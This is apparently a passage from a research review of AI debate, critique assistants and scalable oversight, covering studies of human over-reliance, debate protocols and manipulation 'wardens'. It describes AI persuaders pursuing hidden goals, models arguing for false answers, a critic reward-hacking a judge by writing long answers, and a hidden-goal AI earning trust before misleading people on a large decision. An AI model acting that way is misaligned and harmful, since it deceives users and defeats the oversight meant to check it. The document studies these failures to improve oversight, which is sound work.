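| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |

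The groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but people who read the explanations missed more than half of the errors. They were as confident in their judgements as the other groups. They also had more trust in the AI that produced the answers, although they trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

However, the explanations were unusually misleading. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check whether each answer was correct, but they instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected to wrong answers anyway. The result is therefore best read as a warning about critics that approve answers they should question, and an honest critic would presumably do less harm.

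Explanations seem less harmful when people can easily check them. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people looked at eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and two pieces of evidence that they could open with one click. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain. Participants chose to use the verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. Neither kind of explanation detectably changed these rates.

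In Warren and colleagues' experiment, nearly two-thirds of participants opened both pieces of evidence for every claim. Those given explanations opened less of it, but they could use it when an explanation looked wrong. Participants in Irons and colleagues' explanation group couldn't open the article at all, which may be why they did so much worse. But Warren and colleagues had no group without access to the evidence, so their experiment can't show how much it helped. Their participants could also ask for more research, which is easier than deciding that a verdict is wrong.

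### Are people responding to the arguments?

If people mostly deferred to AI systems, what the systems said would matter little. *Just the Facts* tested this by changing one feature at a time in conversations where an AI argued against people's conspiracy beliefs. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale in the standard version, but by only 3.8 points when the AI was instructed to persuade without evidence or counterarguments.

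Other changes didn't clearly weaken the effect. Belief fell by 11.6 points when the AI aimed to inform rather than persuade, and by 13.8 points when its replies were about half as long. In a second experiment, a single message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, so people didn't need much time to build up trust in the AI.

Facts and counterarguments therefore accounted for most of the effect, but belief still fell without them. The AI without facts still said that the theory was false, told more stories and appealed more to empathy. Some of the 3.8-point drop may also have been unrelated to its message, since belief fell by 1.4 points in the second experiment among people who had talked to an AI about something else.

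The conversations reduced belief somewhat more among people who trusted AI more. Across three experiments with 2,594 people, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale added about two points to the fall in belief. But the conversations still reduced belief by nearly 11 points among people whose trust was well below average.

People also respond differently to an argument than to a bare verdict. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then received advice from GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. Some students could discuss the question with it, while others saw only a one-line hint naming the answer.

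Among students who initially disagreed with the AI and never learned the correct answers, the AI persuaded them through discussion 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 48% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Students who saw only hints followed 25% of the right ones and 32% of the wrong ones. Arguments therefore made the AI more persuasive and also helped students tell when it was right. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and it used questions on which students already felt confident.

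However, people can be moved by stated facts without checking them. Someone may believe that fire couldn't have brought down the Twin Towers because burning jet fuel doesn't melt steel. An AI might reply that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point. The person can see that this answers their reason, but unless they look up how steel behaves, they are taking the fact itself on trust.

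People who respond this way will reject criticism that is irrelevant or illogical, but may accept criticism based on invented facts. *Just the Facts* didn't test an AI that argued with invented evidence, so it can't show whether people would resist one. Other results suggest they might not. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were very poor at telling when their partner's claims were false. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, AI systems arguing for wrong answers made false statements in 94% of conversations, yet they often succeeded.

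How well people resist false arguments seems to depend on what they already know. Across Jones and colleagues' four experiments, when people were 50% confident in their initial answer, AI systems were about as persuasive when arguing for falsehoods as for truths. At 90% confidence, the systems were about 17 percentage points more successful when arguing for the truth, mostly because people who were confidently right were hard to mislead. A critique assistant is most useful to people who know little about a subject, but they are also the least able to tell whether its criticism is right.

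### Learning how far to trust an AI

Someone who can't judge an argument can still learn from the adviser's record. Jones and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.5 hold four conversations with each student, arguing for the right answer with some students and for the wrong answer with others. In a fifth conversation, it argued against a correct answer that the student was very confident about. The table shows how often students switched to the wrong answer.

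| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students didn't see the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

The AI's record affected trust among students who saw the correct answers. Without that feedback, students trusted an AI that had always been wrong about as much as one that had always been right. The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

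Feedback didn't fully protect people either. In an earlier experiment, 61% of students accepted the AI's answer to a final question they felt unsure about, even after seeing it get four questions wrong. Students who had caught the AI making errors also couldn't tell whether it was mistaken or had instructions to mislead them. This matters for critique assistants because a user might respond to honest mistakes by checking the assistant's work more carefully, but should probably stop using one that is misleading her on purpose.

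People may give AI systems more credit than humans for a good record. In the final experiment, GPT-5 persuaded people 90% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, and 55% if it had been right in two of them. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

This doesn't necessarily mean that people are more receptive to an adviser because it is an AI. The researchers called both kinds of adviser "an advisor". Although 94% of people who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI, its explanations were also better than the humans'. About half of the people who talked to a human thought their adviser was an AI, and they were persuaded about as often as the rest of that group. That suggests an AI label has little effect by itself, but people formed these impressions during the conversation, so only an experiment that assigns labels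 at random could settle the question.

### When deference makes sense

Someone who always followed the critic in the first example would judge 80 of the 100 claims correctly, compared with 74 for the user who weighed its arguments. So deferring can be the best strategy for someone who knows that a critic is more reliable than she is.

Jain and colleagues' assistant was right about 87.7% of all the sentences, while individual workers without help were right about 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, a majority vote of workers was right more often, by 71.3% to 60.5%. The researchers measured the assistant's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and counting how often it reached the same verdict. Using its verdict when it was confident and the workers' vote otherwise raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the workers could see the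 assistant's search results and quotations.

In this system, AI decided about 85% of the cases. The improvement might be smaller on new sentences, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. The improvement also depended on sending each sentence to the better judge. Showing people the assistant's confidence and letting them decide didn't work as well. People who saw a verdict with a confidence score over-relied on it, even though the assistant's confidence in these verdicts was at most 62%.

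Trust in a critic also has to rest on a record that someone has checked. A fund's returns may take years to arrive, and even a good fund may do badly by chance, so a customer can't easily learn from experience whether her critic is reliable. She would need published error rates from tests on similar advice.

Even a genuine record of accuracy doesn't guarantee that a critic will be right next time. The students who saw GPT-4.5 get four questions right were the most likely to follow it when it was wrong. An AI with a hidden goal could exploit this by giving good advice on small matters before bad advice on a large one. The more a decision matters, the more worthwhile it is to check even a critic with a good record.

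### Better answers without better skills

If people weigh a critic's arguments, they might learn to spot similar problems themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested this by following 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether pairs of headlines and images were real or fake, discussed them with GPT-4o and judged them again. They then judged new pairs without help.

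Discussing a pair with the AI raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. People who started with the wrong answer changed it 81% of the time, while those who started with the right one almost always kept it. But this can't show whether they weighed the AI's arguments, because the researchers had already removed the pairs that the AI got wrong. Someone who always followed the AI would have done very well.

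The new pairs are a better test of skill. By week four, accuracy on them was 15.3 points lower than in the first session, and the decline was almost entirely on fakes. Accuracy before any help, measured at the start of each session, was 6.8 points lower by week four, which could be due to chance.

These results give no sign that people learned to detect fakes, but they are weaker evidence that the AI made people worse at it. The study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so boredom could explain some of the decline. Rani and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have contributed, since people seemed to partly recover between sessions. A drop right after using the AI also doesn't show a permanent loss of skill.

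A user who only wants to avoid a bad fund may not mind learning nothing, as long as the critic is available next time. Learning matters more if she will also face persuasion without the critic, or if nobody else is checking whether the critic is right.

### Making people more likely to check

The simplest improvement is to put the evidence next to the criticism. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10–28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. In their own experiment, where the evidence opened on the same page, 64% looked at all of it. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". People who trusted the AI more tended to use the evidence less, so checking may be least common among those most inclined to defer to the AI.

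The evidence must also be complete enough and come from a source that people can identify. Irons and colleagues found signs that short extracts worked less well for answers that combined information from several parts of an article. Warren and colleagues hid the names of their sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable. A critique assistant should therefore name each source and let users open the full document. It could also show the relevant passage before its verdict, since people in Jain and colleagues' experiment used quotations well when they had no verdict to follow.

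Another approach is to ask users for their own judgement before showing them any criticism. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. But it isn't enough by itself. In Jones and colleagues' study, all the students answered the questions before talking to the AI, and many still gave up right answers. In Rani and colleagues' study, participants also made a first judgement each time but didn't get better at spotting fakes.

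The critic could also ask questions, such as what the fund pays on average after fees. In Rani and colleagues' study, people whose AI asked more guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes before they got help (r = 0.46), while people whose AI gave away the answer at the start tended to be worse (r = −0.31). These are correlations, and people who were already good at the task may have prompted different conversations. Guiding questions were also associated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversations, so a tool that teaches people may help them less with the immediate decision.

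Presenting the case for each answer has a similar drawback. Jain and colleagues cite studies in which contrasting explanations made people less likely to accept wrong advice but more likely to reject right advice.

The best design may also change as users improve. When Jain and colleagues tested the same pool of workers again after the workers had gained more practice, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the sentences where the assistant was least confident, the quotations no longer helped, and workers who saw its full output, including the verdict and confidence score, did worse than those who had no help.

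## How evenly matched must the critic and the persuader be?

Jain and colleagues' assistant became less useful as the workers improved, so how capable a critic must be depends on the listener as well as the persuader. There are three gaps in ability to consider.

The critic's ability relative to the persuader's affects whether it can see what is wrong with the persuader's case, and its ability relative to the judge's affects whether it can tell her anything she couldn't have worked out alone. How much help the judge needs depends partly on the gap in ability between her and the persuader.

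If the critic and the persuader are equally able, both are ahead of the judge by the same amount. Most debate experiments, including Khan and colleagues', use two copies of one model, so they can't show whether the critic's lead over the judge or the persuader's lead matters. They also leave out a customer who runs a small critic on her phone while talking to a company's best model. Her critic is much weaker than the persuader and may be no better informed than she is.

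Ability also has more than one component. Carro and colleagues point out that a debater assigned a false statement has to argue consistently against its own knowledge, which is a different skill from answering the question correctly.

### Winning debates and being right

Researchers often measure these gaps with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which only the difference between two ratings matters. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected win rate of

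1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equally rated players each win half the time. A 100-point lead gives an expected win rate of 64%, a 200-point lead 76%, and a 400-point lead 91%.

A debater wins when the judge chooses its answer, whether or not that answer is right. A model can therefore raise its rating by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes early training runs in which nothing restricted what the critic wrote. The critic quickly dominated by writing at great length, because the AI judge favoured long answers.

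Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, separated persuasiveness from accuracy by giving each debater two ratings, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong ones. The judge's accuracy depends on the difference between the honest debater's rating and the dishonest debater's.

Suppose that arguing for the truth gives a debater a 100-point advantage. If the debaters are equally skilled, the honest one wins 64% of the time, and this stays the same if both improve by 300 points. If only the dishonest debater improves, the honest one's win rate falls to 50% when the skill gap is 100 points, 36% at 200, and 15% at 400. On this model, the judge does no worse than chance as long as the persuader's lead in skill is no larger than the critic's advantage from arguing for the truth.

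All the debaters in Kenton and colleagues' experiment were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. Khan and colleagues had found that this advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive, but Kenton and colleagues saw no clear trend across a wider range of questions. Stronger debaters made the judge only slightly more accurate, mainly on questions about a text the judge couldn't see. When Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote four versions of each argument and submitted the most persuasive, its rating appeared to rise, but judges were not significantly more accurate.

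### Judges can be too weak or too strong

Kenton and colleagues also had four AI models of different strengths judge debates between copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The results below are for questions on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, where no text was hidden from the judge.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Lower |
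| GPT-3.5 | Higher |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the debates. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so it had little to learn from them. Debate may therefore help only judges between these two in ability, and the evidence for even that is thin, because GPT-3.5's improvement was barely statistically significant. These are old models, but a newer small model, Gemma-3-4B, also did worse after debates in Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment.

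In another comparison, the stronger model argued for its own answer. Without an opponent, judges found its wrong answers about as convincing as its right ones. With an equally strong opponent, judges rejected many more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. Because the model was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type, the opponent didn't improve the judges' overall accuracy.

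A less adversarial format may suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI consultants worked through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% but worsened those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The comparison used only one pair of consultants, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The format also requires both sides to cooperate, which a persuader with a hidden goal has no reason to do.

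In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what happens as the gap between debaters and judge widens. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. On three of four sets of questions, stronger judges did better, but the debaters' strength made little difference. The small effect of debater strength makes sense if both debaters improve together, because their gains largely cancel out. On the fourth set, neither the judge's strength nor the debaters' made much difference.

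Engels and colleagues fitted trend lines to these results to estimate how often a weaker system could successfully oversee a stronger one. The success rate falls as the gap widens, to 51.7% at 400 points, and then levels off near 50%. A judge who guessed would also be right half the time, so debate would provide almost no protection at 400 points. The estimate already allows for intermediate steps, in which each system that passes oversight helps to oversee a slightly stronger one.

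The 51.7% figure is an extrapolation, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. Each set also had just 20 questions. The 400-point gap is in general ability, so it doesn't mean the stronger system would win 91% of debates.

### When the critic knows more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, gives the most detailed evidence on the gap between critic and judge. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a problem and defended it. A copy of that model acted as the critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model, which could always see the problem and the solution, then judged whether the solution was right. In consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer, which had also chosen its own answer.

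The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The table shows how often the critic and the judge were wrong about whether a solution was correct.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Judge alone | Critic | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
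| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 21.7% | 10.7% | 19.5% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 24.2% | 9.1% | 19.2% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 37.0% | 21.9% | 30.3% | 19.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 16.7% | 20.3% | 18.1% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 25.1% | 23.7% | 23.6% | 22.4% |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in the first three pairings but not in the last two. The main score averages the judge's accuracy on right solutions and on wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. Debate raised this score by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points in the first three pairings. In the last two, it changed by 1.4 and −0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

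Most of debate's gain over consultancy came from rejecting more wrong solutions. Out of 100 programming solutions, Qwen3.5-35B wrongly approved 16 after consultancy and about nine after debate. It wrongly rejected three or four in both cases.

The researchers conclude that debate helped when two conditions were both met. One is that the critic tells right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge does alone, so the critic's accuracy has to be compared with the judge's. The study's figures imply that Claude Opus 4.6, as critic, caught 49% of wrong solutions and objected to 3% of right ones. The gpt-oss-120B critic did about as well on its own task, with 47% and 4%. But the Opus judge was wrong 37% of the time alone, so it had a lot to gain, while the gpt-oss judge alone already made fewer mistakes than its critic.

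Being better at solving the problems wasn't enough either. Working alone, gpt-oss-120B solved 68% of the programming tasks and its judge solved 59%, but gpt-oss-120B was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions.

The other condition is that the judge must check the critic's claims. Claude Opus read a selection of transcripts and recorded whether judges had tested the solution or worked through the problem themselves. In the three successful pairings, judges had done so in at least 91% of their correct verdicts after debate. The weaker judges did less of their own checking when they had a critic. Their share fell from 82% after consultancy to 31% after debate for gpt-oss, and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B.

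In one successful case, a program had to build a tree (a branching network) whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. Without the critic, the judge mostly retraced the examples in the problem and approved the program. After the critic pointed out that the program accepted totals too small for any tree to have, the judge worked through its own small example and confirmed the bug. In a case from the gpt-oss pairing, the critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for zero and approved it with 99% confidence.

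A single critique gave most of the benefit. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening response reached the same verdict as after a full debate in 94–99% of cases. Stopping after that response cut the cost in the first Qwen pairing from about six cents a problem to two. On the programming tasks, adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't produce a similar gain. A critique assistant may therefore not need to argue back and forth with the persuader, at least when the judge can see the whole answer.

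Upgrading the judge from Qwen3.5-35B to Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic, cut debate's advantage over consultancy from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge did better than the weaker one without a critic, and about as well with one. Simplifying the original judge's instructions also cut the advantage, to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider a more reliable estimate than 14.0.

The researchers warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the study can't show whether either is enough on its own. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, which might explain the pattern.

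### Weak wardens against strong persuaders

The warden simulations in Wachowiak and colleagues' study test a critic that is weaker than the persuader. AI models played every role in 14 situations, such as a sales representative pushing a charity to buy a premium subscription it doesn't need. The researchers used seven model families, and in each family the strongest of three models played the persuader and the weakest played the user.

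| Warden | How often the persuader achieved its hidden goal |
| --- | --- |
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak (the same model as the user) | 13.5% |
| Mid-tier | 12.8% |
| Strong (the same model as the persuader) | 10.8% |

A weak warden reduced the persuader's success by 21.2 percentage points, and a strong one reduced it by only 2.7 points more. The difference between the weak and strong wardens was statistically significant, but the mid-tier warden wasn't clearly different from either.

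The researchers also tested the weakest model from each family as a warden against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, while weak models played the users. All seven wardens reduced manipulation. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the tiny Gemma 3 4B best balanced stopping manipulation with leaving honest advice alone.

However, wardens also raised false alarms, which lowered honest agents' success by an average of 14.8 points across the three tiers, compared with 8.6 in the experiment with people. Wardens lowered manipulative agents' success by 22.3 points. If half of all agents were manipulative, and every failed manipulation counted as a good decision, a warden would add only about four good decisions per 100. It would do more harm than good if fewer than about 40% of agents were manipulative, compared with about 20% with human users.

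Some of the protection may come from making the user suspicious. Wachowiak and colleagues tried replacing the warden with instructions telling the user to watch for urgency, guilt and flattery and to ask for evidence. The instructions worked about as well as some wardens, though several wardens did better. The content of the warnings also mattered. Explanations protected users better than fixed notices of risk did.

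These results may not carry over to people. In the four situations also tested with humans, simulated users were harder to manipulate than people when they had no warden, and when they had one, they usually followed its advice much more closely. No single model predicted people's choices well, partly because each model tended to make the same decision every time. Wachowiak and colleagues therefore use the simulations to compare wardens, not to estimate how vulnerable people are. People who need more convincing than these simulated users might benefit more from a strong warden, but the human experiment can't show whether they would because it tested only one warden.

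### Why a weak warden might help when a weak critic doesn't

The weak wardens prevented most of the manipulation, even though they were the same models as the users they protected. This seems to conflict with the results from the programming tasks, where critics that were no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions gave no clear benefit.

One possible explanation is that spotting pressure takes less skill than refuting a technical claim. A warden can notice that a broker keeps pushing Harbor after the customer has refused it, even if it can't work out which fund is better. A critic of a computer program has to understand the program well enough to find where it fails. Gemma's results fit this, since the 4B model was one of the best wardens but a poor judge of Carro and colleagues' debates.

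This is an interpretation, and some evidence goes against it. Smith and colleagues couldn't get a language model to identify manipulative tactics reliably, which suggests that even this kind of criticism can be difficult. However, noticing that something is wrong may be easier than naming the tactic.

The two studies also measured success differently. The 13.5% figure for wardens doesn't include false alarms, so a warden that objected to everything would do well on it. A critic that objected to every program would do badly, because the critics' score also penalised rejecting correct solutions. Part of the apparent conflict may therefore come from the wardens' uncounted false alarms.

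If this interpretation is right, a small critic model on a customer's phone could protect her from a broker who invents a deadline, but not from one who calmly presents a subtly wrong calculation. The second broker may be the more realistic threat, because in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments persuasion was closely correlated with the number of factual claims.

An experiment could test this by having one persuader promote the same bad fund in two ways. It would pressure some customers with guilt and a false deadline but make no false claims about the fund's returns. It would put no pressure on others but hide an error in the expected-value calculation. Weak, mid-tier and strong critics would each watch both kinds of conversation, as well as honest ones with real deadlines and correct calculations. A comparison group would get only a general instruction to be sceptical.

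If this interpretation is right, weak critics would do almost as well as strong ones against pressure, but much worse against the hidden error, even after counting false alarms. If the sceptical instruction worked as well as a weak critic in both cases, the critic would be helping mainly by making people suspicious. The customers should be people rather than AI models, and the researchers should test the customers' financial knowledge beforehand to measure how much more each critic knows than the person it advises.

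## When does a capable critic still fail?

A critic as capable as the persuader can still fail. It may correctly reject a conclusion but be unable to find the mistake in the argument. It may make the same mistake as the persuader, or the persuader's arguments may lead it to accept a wrong conclusion.

### A flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with people as debaters and judges, partly on physics problems, and found ways to stop several kinds of cheating. For example, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning suited them. The remedy, *cross-examination*, is to save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, so that its opponent can later question the copy, which has no record of what was said since. A customer's critique assistant could cross-examine a persuader this way only if the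 persuader's provider gave it access to saved copies.

In the *obfuscated arguments problem*, a dishonest debater makes a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. The researchers who described the problem had no remedy for it.

Suppose an argument depends on all 100 of its steps, and exactly one is wrong. The judge has time to check five. If the critic can name the wrong step, one check is enough. If it can't, five random checks will find the mistake only 5% of the time. A judge who started out thinking there was a 50% chance of such a mistake should still put it at about 49% after five checks find nothing.

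The critic can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. But a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument of the same length, and the judge would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a number so large that nobody can find its prime factors, although a mathematical test shows that it has some. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that no prime factor is below X and none is above it. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't always tell which, because that would let them factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn that mistakes in the test are much easier to find than the factors. Honest and dishonest arguments about physics were harder to tell apart. Even partly written out, some honest arguments contained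 around 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for mistakes or still holds when a few steps are wrong. If a 100-step argument fails only when at least 30 steps are wrong, checking five random steps will find an error in a failed argument at least about 84% of the time.

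Experts often know things they can't turn into a short argument. An analyst who has seen hundreds of funds may rightly distrust one even if they can't give reasons a customer could check. An AI critic may have the same problem. Saunders and colleagues' models could sometimes tell that an answer was bad without being able to explain why.

Obfuscation is a bigger worry in long technical arguments, such as a financial model or a large computer program, than in an ordinary sales conversation, where it is probably not the main danger. Barnes and Christiano note that dishonest debaters in free-form debates have easier tactics, such as steering attention away from their weak points.

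### Changing the rules of debate

One reply, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to make the persuader write out a complete argument in steps that a person could judge. The critic goes through the steps and disputes one, and the person judges only that step. The method is "doubly efficient" because an honest debater needs little more computing power than it would take to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. A person could therefore help to check a whole contract by reading a small, fixed number of sentences.

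Requiring the persuader to spell out every step lets the critic find the flaw, but it may also make the written argument enormous. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a person can judge may be too long for an AI to produce, even if the AI's own reasoning is short.

Human judgements also vary, so later versions of the protocol treat each one as a probability. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version with cross-examination that works for problems with a *Lipschitz* property, which limits how much a small change in those probabilities can change the final answer. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead studies protocols in which a single AI proves its answer to the verifier without an opponent.

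*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes who has to find the mistake. The persuader, or *prover*, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the critic, or *estimator*, gives each one a probability of being true. The persuader must then choose a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the two sides debate that smaller claim in the same way. If neither side can find a mistake, the critic wins.

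In the 100-step example, the critic could give each step a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the conclusion has only a 37% chance of being true. A dishonest persuader who doesn't know where the flaw is can't show that any particular estimate is unreasonable.

An honest persuader with a sound 100-step argument may have the same difficulty. The guarantee that honest persuaders can win therefore requires *stability*, which means roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. The 100-step chain isn't stable, but a conclusion that needs only 60 of 100 independent pieces of evidence to be right is much more stable, because it remains almost certain when each piece has a 99% chance of being right.

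An honest critic with about as much computing power as a dishonest persuader can win on average, even without stability. But if every workable way of breaking down a true claim is unstable, the claim is rejected under the rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these false alarms for the sake of safety. They argue that people should distrust any conclusion that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise judgements.

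The guarantee also applies better to training a model in a laboratory than to talking with somebody else's chatbot. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct their winning critic by repeatedly playing the persuader against itself, which requires a fixed persuader that they can run. The guarantee also holds only on average across questions, so it is less reassuring if the persuader can choose the question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) addresses this limit with a protocol whose guarantees hold in the worst case.

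These results are mathematical and still changing. An early version of the prover-estimator paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of its authors later found and corrected the error. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says the protocol still needs empirical testing.

### When the judge makes the mistake

All these protocols reduce a large dispute to small questions for a judge, who may get them wrong. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest AI judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic problems, the judge had made a logical error itself. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use this. Six of the other 12 debates were about ambiguous questions, which the dishonest debater had interpreted to suit its answer.

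People make mistakes too, and a persuader's style can influence which ones they make. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read an AI-written debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a common bias, such as the tendency to be impressed by jargon or length. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

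The uncertainty range is 2.9 to 14.2 points, and none of the four styles had a statistically significant effect on its own. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so jargon or length might have less effect in an ordinary debate. But an AI system trained to persuade judges could learn to select its arguments in a similar way.

Such errors matter more if developers use the verdicts for training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) models debate as a way of teaching an AI system and shows that a small number of wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what the system learns. A mistake in training can also affect everyone who uses the model, rather than just one customer's decision.

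A jury can correct some of these errors. If each of seven judges is wrong on 20% of questions, independently of the others, the majority is wrong on about 3%. But if all seven misjudge the same 20% of questions, the majority is wrong on 20%. A jury therefore helps with random lapses but not with a style of argument that fools most people. The same limit applies to panels of people who vote after a debate.

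Better debate rules might help with shared errors. A post by a UK AISI researcher, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers judges who are wrong on a small but unknown fraction of questions. It discusses how to make debate less sensitive to these errors, but presents this as only a partial solution.

### Sharing the persuader's blind spots

A critic built on the same model as the persuader is less useful against mistakes than against lies, because it may have learned the same falsehood. When the persuader lies, the model may have learned the correct information, so the critic may have access to it too.

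Suppose a persuader makes 100 claims and 20 are wrong. A critic judges each claim true or false and misjudges 20. The critic's value depends on how much the two sets of mistakes overlap.

| Where the critic makes its 20 mistakes | Persuader's errors caught | False alarms | Chance a claim is wrong when the critic agrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independently of the persuader's errors | 16 of 20 | 16 | 6% |
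| 12 on claims the persuader also gets wrong | 8 of 20 | 8 | 14% |
| All on claims the persuader also gets wrong | None | None | 20% |

The critic is 80% accurate in every row, but the one in the last row is useless because its agreement provides no information. That agreement still makes a wrong claim look more credible. Comparing the three critics by accuracy alone would not reveal this difference.

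Adding more critics doesn't help much if their errors are correlated. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, gives a formula for how much the share of mistaken judges on a panel varies. The formula implies that K judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ vary as much as

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The middle row of the table has a correlation of 0.5. Seven critics that overlap this much are worth 1.75 independent ones by this measure, and no number of them is ever worth more than two.

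In the study, the best single judge was right about whether answers were correct 89.55% of the time, compared with 89.61% for the best of ten three-judge juries. The top judges shared most of their mistakes. When judges debated each other, no group beat its strongest member.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with *decision models*, which are cheaper systems built to choose between options rather than write text, and found a similar overlap in their errors. On 84 items that one decision model got wrong with high confidence, a jury of three language models gave the same wrong answer 82 times. No jury was significantly more accurate than the best single judge, although the researchers picked that judge using the same data, which favours it. Some of the apparent shared errors may come from mistakes in the reference scores.

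Critics don't always overlap this much. Litvak's AI reviewers caught many more errors together than any of them did alone. Pooling their findings also keeps an error that only one reviewer noticed, which a jury's majority vote would discard. A tool that uses several critics should therefore pool specific objections that the user can check rather than report how many critics objected. But it would also pool their false alarms, and it would still miss anything that none of them noticed.

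### When the persuader wins over the critic

A critic has to read the persuader's arguments, and they may change its own view. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) measured this by asking nine AI models to take sides on controversial issues, with and without arguments written by people. Five models answered questions on 107 issues, and the other four answered questions on ten issues where the first five strongly disagreed.

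A critic that seems neutral when tested alone may take a side once it has read the persuader's case. When asked whether cities should take down historic statues, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose each side half the time. It favoured removal every time after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time after reading only arguments against it. Claude Opus 4 often refused to give an opinion on political questions, including 83.3% of the time on gun control, but these refusals largely disappeared once it had read arguments, even balanced ones.

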